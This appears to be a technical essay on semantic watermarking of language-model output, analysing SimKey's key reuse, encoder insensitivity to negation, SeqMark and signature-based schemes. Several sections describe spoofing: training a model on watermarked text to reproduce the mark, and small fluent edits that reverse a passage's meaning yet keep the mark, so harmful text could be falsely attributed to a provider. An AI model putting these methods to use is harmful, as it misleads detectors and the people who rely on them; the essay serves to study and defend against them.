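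When different meanings share a key, the harm comes from using the same key repeatedly. Sharing a key doesn't make unmarked text look marked, because a person who writes without the key still chooses words independently of it.

### What reuse does to the text

Under exponential-minimum sampling, a token with probability p and pseudorandom number ξ beats all the others with probability

ξ^((1−p)/p)

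if the other tokens' numbers are random. Suppose "the" has probability 0.2 at many points in a report on a council meeting, so the exponent is 4. Under a key that gives "the" a ξ of 0.99, the generator picks it 96% of the time. Under a key that gives it 0.3, the generator picks it less than 1% of the time. Averaged over all values of ξ, the rate is exactly 20%.

That average is the distortion-free property, and Kodama and colleagues include a proof of it. The proof covers one token and a freshly drawn key. It does not cover a key that returns every few words. If the report uses only four keys, the rate for "the" will typically miss 20% by about 13 percentage points. Even across all 64 keys, it will typically miss by about 3 points, and the error will stay the same in everything the model writes until the provider changes the salt. (These figures assume that the competing words vary from place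 to place.)

Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) make the same distinction in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*. Many schemes preserve the model's distribution within one response but may distort it noticeably over repeated queries. A stronger property, undetectability, requires that nobody without the key can tell the marked model from the unmarked one, however many queries they make. SimKey has no proof of undetectability, and such a proof is very unlikely to be possible with only 64 keys.

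Nobody seems to have measured repetition in SimKey's output. The closest evidence is in *SAMark*, which counted sentences that duplicated an earlier sentence in the same text. In book summaries from a Mistral model, duplicates made up 10.2% of sentences with exponential-minimum sampling, 8.9% with SemStamp, 0.4% with a green list and 0.2% with SynthID-Text. Kodama and colleagues found that SimKey leaves perplexity unchanged, but perplexity is a poor test for repetition because, as *SAMark* points out, repetitive text is easy to predict and can score deceptively well.

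If SimKey adopted SynthID-Text's rule against reusing a key within a response, it could mark at most 64 tokens, and only a handful in a response that stays on one topic.

### Easier to learn, harder to count

Reuse also gives an observer more examples of the tokens each key makes more likely. By Kirchenbauer and colleagues' estimate, the number of tokens a brute-force attack needs is the number of keys times the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion tokens for a one-token hash and 3.2 million for 64 keys. The second figure is too low, since an observer of SimKey doesn't know the hyperplanes or which index the generator used at each step. But SimKey would have to be nearly 800 times harder to learn per key to match the one-token hash.

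Models can learn a one-token hash from samples alone. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, a model trained on another model's watermarked output reproduced the watermark in its own text. Its harmful responses had a median p-value of 0.002 at a median length of 593 tokens, so someone using a detector could have blamed the original model for them.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a scheme that derives a single green list from the meaning of a whole text. Among the most frequent tokens in 5,000 marked versions of one text, 53–66% were green, compared with 80–82% for a green list keyed by the preceding token. If half the vocabulary is green, 53–66% is not far above chance. However, the test counted only frequent tokens, and a better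 method might recover more of the list.

Reusing keys also distorts SimKey's p-values, which assume independent tokens. Suppose a person writes a 100-token passage about the council in which "the" occurs ten times, with the same four signatures each time. At a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, the detector would flag about 3% of such passages, averaged over salts. If a provider's salt happened to give "the" a cost near zero under those signatures, the detector would flag about 10%.

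These rates are calculated, not measured. A threshold set on real unmarked text would correct the average rate, but it wouldn't protect people who write about the unlucky subject from false detection. *SAMark* has a related weakness. Its detector infers the favoured directions from the text itself, so an unmarked text whose sentences cluster in a few regions can score high.

### Small edits that reverse a claim

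More keys would not help if the encoder gave a sentence and its negation nearly the same embedding. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" and with its negation. Across nine encoders, the cosine similarity was 0.82–0.95 for the paraphrase and 0.93–0.97 for the negation. The negation scored higher than the paraphrase on eight encoders, and both scored 0.95 on the ninth.

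The example is worse than average. In a larger set of sentence pairs that people rated nearly equivalent, the paraphrase was closer to the original than the negation was in 77% of cases. For pairs with somewhat lower ratings, the paraphrase was closer about half the time.

Changed facts can be even harder for an encoder to detect. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, built a test set from encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts, short stories and reasoning problems. For each text, a language model wrote a faithful rewrite and a near-copy with one altered fact, such as "beryllium" for "magnesium" in an account of a physics calculation. The average cosine similarity to the original was 0.992 for the altered copies and 0.827 for the faithful rewrites. In 99.6% of 8,327 cases, the altered copy was closer to the original than the faithful rewrite was.

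The comparison makes the encoder look somewhat worse than it is, because the rewrites averaged 574 words and the originals 116. Extra words lower a rewrite's similarity to the original, and the gap between the rewrites and the altered copies grew with the length of the rewrite. But even in the quarter of cases where the rewrites expanded the text least, the altered copies' similarity scores were 0.12 higher on average.

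Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited software that accepts a rewritten instruction if its embedding stays close enough to the original's. The software accepted all 15 faithful rewrites, whose cosine similarities to the originals ranged from 0.869 to 0.993, and all 56 edits that broke the meaning, whose similarities ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997. One of those 56 edits changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and had a similarity of 0.961.

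*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which a long sentence about research grants had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with a negated version but only 0.96 with a version that changed "may be" to "may very well be".

The table shows the chance that a four-bit key stays the same at each of these cosines, calculated from SimHash's formula. The percentages for Adeola's averages are approximate.

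| Source | Cosine, altered meaning | Key kept | Cosine, faithful rewrite | Key kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adeola, averages | 0.992 | 85% | 0.827 | 43% |
| Cao, polar bears, one encoder | 0.94 | 63% | 0.82 | 42% |
| *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* | 0.98 | 77% | 0.96 | 68% |
| Frias, full ranges | 0.832–0.9997 | 44–97% | 0.869–0.993 | 49–86% |

No threshold can separate two groups whose ranges overlap like this, and neither can SimHash, because its collision probability depends only on the angle between the embeddings. When the encoder places the reversed claim closer to the original than the paraphrase, the reversal is more likely to keep the original's key. The closer text is still more likely to keep the key with longer signatures, margins or error correction.

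Encoders do capture some meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that changed a similar share of the words, the two best encoders separated them fairly well, with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, although each comparison used only ten pairs of each kind. But embeddings also reflect wording, and people reverse a claim by changing one word, while they paraphrase it by changing most of them. In Frias's material, a typical reversal had a word overlap of 0.72 with the original, compared with 0.06 for a full restatement.

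SimKey's own encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, did better in *GSM-SEM* (2026), which compares variants of school mathematics problems. It placed paraphrased problems closest to the originals, and problems with swapped entities and changed content farther away. But those variants went through two rounds of changes, so the result is weak evidence of how the encoder would treat a single altered number.

Adeola fine-tuned the encoder to place the faithful rewrite closer to the original than the altered copy, which brought their average cosine similarities to the original to 0.982 for the rewrite and 0.950 for the altered copy. At those values, a four-bit key would survive 78% of rewrites and 65% of alterations. However, the altered copy was still closer to the original in 71% of cases. The new encoder also gave lower similarity scores to texts with omissions, so a watermark built on it might lose its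 key when someone shortened the text.

### Text that keeps its mark after its meaning has changed

Kodama and colleagues claim that harmful additions remove the watermark, but their evidence comes from random word replacements. A person who wants to discredit a provider would make a few fluent changes instead.

Changing "withhold" to "administer" in a marked passage of 100 tokens can change only the next eight keys if each key depends on an eight-token context. If each context moves by 16°, as the whole sentence did in Frias's audit, each of those keys has a 31% chance of changing. On average, the passage would lose about two or three keys and the evidence from the altered word, leaving at least 96 tokens' worth of evidence. If the altered word is the last one, no key changes.

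Liu and colleagues measured the problem in a different scheme, Liu and Bu's Adaptive, which uses a sentence encoder to turn the preceding text into a green list. They had a language model reverse the sentiment of watermarked texts with as few changes as possible, or insert hate speech. The table gives the AUC on 200 web texts watermarked by an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. A provider would want high values in the first two columns and values of 0.5 or lower in the other two.

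| Scheme | Unedited | Paraphrased | Sentiment reversed | Hate speech inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, one-token hash | 1.000 | 0.727 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Unigram | 0.995 | 0.820 | 0.984 | 0.995 |
| Adaptive | 0.998 | 0.722 | 0.965 | 0.994 |
| Contrastive scheme | 0.980 | 0.720 | 0.347 | 0.344 |

Adaptive's watermark was much easier to detect after edits that reversed the text's sentiment than after paraphrases that kept it. In both tests with changed meaning, it was barely better than a green list that ignores meaning. Liu and colleagues attribute this to encoders that are insensitive to small edits, and *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) gives the same explanation. SimKey is a different method, but it also uses an off-the-shelf encoder and a key that depends only on earlier text. Its claim about harmful additions is therefore unproven,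 and probably false for small fluent edits.

Liu and colleagues propose the remedy in the last row. They train the encoder on triplets of an original, a paraphrase and a text with reversed sentiment or inserted hate speech, so the paraphrase stays close to the original and the altered text moves away. They also compute the green list from the whole text, so a change anywhere can affect every token. When they gave the trained encoder only the preceding text, it protected much less well against changes in the second half.

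A generator cannot embed a whole text before writing it, so the scheme first produces an unmarked answer and then has the model paraphrase it with the watermark. This requires generating each answer twice. The detector computes the list from the suspect text.

An AUC of about 0.35 means that altered texts tend to score lower than ordinary unmarked ones. Perhaps the training pushes their embeddings so far away that many green tokens turn red. The tests used the same kinds of edits as the training, so they don't show that the scheme would detect a changed dose or a swapped name. Robustness to paraphrase did not improve on this data either. On a set of long answers to questions, though, it was slightly higher than the one-token green list's (0.810 against 0.780).

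A provider may not want the mark to vanish when an edit changes a passage's meaning. A passage with one changed verb is still almost entirely machine-written, and a detector can correctly flag it as such. But that doesn't show that the model made the altered claim. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) puts both a robust and a fragile watermark in every token. If the robust mark is present and the fragile one is damaged, the text probably came from the model and was later edited. This seems more promising than designing one key to survive every harmless edit and fail after every harmful one.

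### When every good answer lands in the same region

Sentence-level schemes use the embedding for the mark as well as for the key, so close embeddings cause them a different problem. SemStamp needs candidate sentences that fall in different regions, which an open-ended story provides but a translation may not. "The council postponed the vote until Friday" and "The council put off the vote until Friday" are both good translations of the same German sentence, and any encoder suitable for stable keys will place them close together.

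Le, Ritter and Goyal (2026), in *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs*, call this region collapse. They sampled 100 good outputs for each setting and measured their average pairwise cosine and their region entropy,

−Σ P(r) log P(r)

where P(r) is the share of outputs in region r. Higher values mean a more even spread, and the published figures appear to be scaled so that the maximum is 1. SeqMark is their own scheme. The table gives each entropy, followed by the average cosine in brackets.

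| Task | SemStamp | k-SemStamp | SeqMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.19 (0.97) | 0.25 (0.97) | 0.81 (0.01) |
| Summary | 0.39 (0.92) | 0.11 (0.94) | 0.92 (0.03) |
| Open-ended text | 0.71 (0.59) | 0.87 (0.31) | 0.96 (0.01) |

Two translations whose embeddings have a cosine of 0.97 are 14° apart and share a three-bit signature 78% of the time. If all the good translations share one region and a quarter of the regions are valid, then three times out of four no good translation is valid. The generator can then accept a bad translation from a valid region, or use up its attempts and output an unmarked one. In the remaining quarter of cases, every good translation is valid, so a human translator would pass the test as well.

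SeqMark samples up to 50 likely answers to the prompt and subtracts their average embedding from each candidate's embedding before applying SimHash. This removes what the good answers have in common. For example, the invented embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1) are about 11° apart. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. With many samples, the average cosine between embeddings has to fall to about zero, because vectors with their mean subtracted add up to zero.

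Le and colleagues also prove a condition under which centring improves detection. For typical translations with a cosine of 0.97, the condition requires the centred vectors to be at least about 63° apart, which should be true of most pairs.

On single sentences translated from German to English, the F1 score rose from 65.9 for SemStamp to 77.1 for SeqMark. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are marked) and recall (the share of marked texts that the detector flags). An automatic measure of translation quality fell slightly, from 87.4 to 87.1.

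The starting point was very low, though. If the test contained equal numbers of marked and human translations, a detector that flagged everything would score 66.7. Under the same assumption, the published precision and recall imply that SemStamp flagged about half of the human translations and SeqMark flagged 23%. Both rates would be too high for judging a single sentence. On passages of eight to ten sentences, SeqMark detected every marked translation at a 1% false-positive rate, while SemStamp detected 30%.

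SeqMark's detector needs the original prompt and the language model to reproduce the same samples and find their average. Le and colleagues trained a small network to predict the average from the prompt instead, but this lowered F1 from 80.2 to 71.4 in a smaller test.

A more basic problem is robustness, as Le and colleagues acknowledge. A paraphrase of a good translation is another good translation. The encoder should place the two close together so that they receive the same key, but the watermark has to accept some good translations and reject others, which requires them to be far apart. If a paraphrase differs from the original as much as two sampled translations differ from each other, its centred embedding is about 90° from the original's, and a three-bit signature stays the same only one time in eight. In a preliminary experiment, Le and colleagues found that paraphrasing often damaged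 the translations, but current models should be able to paraphrase without doing so.

A scheme could use ordinary embeddings for the key and centred ones for the mark. That would keep the key stable, but a paraphrase could still move the marked sentence out of its valid region.

### Hashes that withstand chosen inputs

Cryptography offers a much stronger promise about which texts count as close. Lin and colleagues build their watermark on property-preserving hashes, which Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan introduced in 2019. Such a hash comes with a procedure, Eval, that takes the hashes of two texts y and y′ and decides whether the texts are close. If Φ(y, y′) is 1 for close texts and 0 for all others, then

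Eval(h, h(y), h(y′)) = Φ(y, y′)

except with negligible probability, even if an attacker with limited computing power knows the hash function h and chooses both texts after seeing it. SimHash's formula holds only for inputs that don't depend on the hyperplanes.

A property-preserving hash can't replace SimHash in SimKey because it doesn't have to give close texts the same hash. Its Eval function needs the hashes of both texts to determine whether they are close, but a generator computing a seed for the next word has only one text to hash.

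Lin and colleagues instead use the hash to sign text. The generator works in blocks of fixed length:

1. It writes a block and computes the block's property-preserving hash.
2. It signs the hash with an ordinary digital signature.
3. It hides the hash and the signature in its choice of words for the next block, using an encoding that tolerates some errors.

The detector extracts the hash and signature from each block, checks the signature, and uses Eval to test whether the previous block is close to the one that the generator signed. The hash is similar to the helper data of a fuzzy extractor, except that it is hidden in the text itself.

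The resulting guarantee, called unforgeability, is that someone who has seen many marked outputs can't feasibly produce a text that is far from all of them and still passes. They would have to break either the digital signature, by signing a new hash, or the property-preserving hash, by attaching a genuine signed hash to a distant text. The guarantee doesn't cover the last block of a passage.

A version of the scheme can also recover the original wording of every block except the last. If someone changes "withhold" to "administer", the text is still close enough to the original to pass, but the detector can show that the model wrote "withhold". This protects against false attribution better than a mark that disappears, because it exposes the edit.

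However, "close" here means a small Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two bit strings differ. The scheme tolerates substitutions in a fixed fraction of positions, but inserting one word shifts everything after it, and a paraphrase changes far more than the scheme can tolerate. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that Hamming distance doesn't account for many ways of removing a watermark, and they hope to extend the method to insertions and deletions. The model also needs enough freedom in its choice of words to fit the hidden data, which a translation or a factual answer may not allow.

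One could apply a property-preserving hash to embeddings instead. Lin and colleagues mention a recent candidate for straight-line distance between vectors, but it rests on a new, little-tested assumption and may be impractical. Such a hash would guarantee that the detector judges the distance between two embeddings correctly, but not that texts with close embeddings mean the same thing. Fairoze and colleagues could easily find images that looked different but had nearly the same embedding. With text, no search is needed, because "withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug" have opposite meanings and nearly the same embedding.
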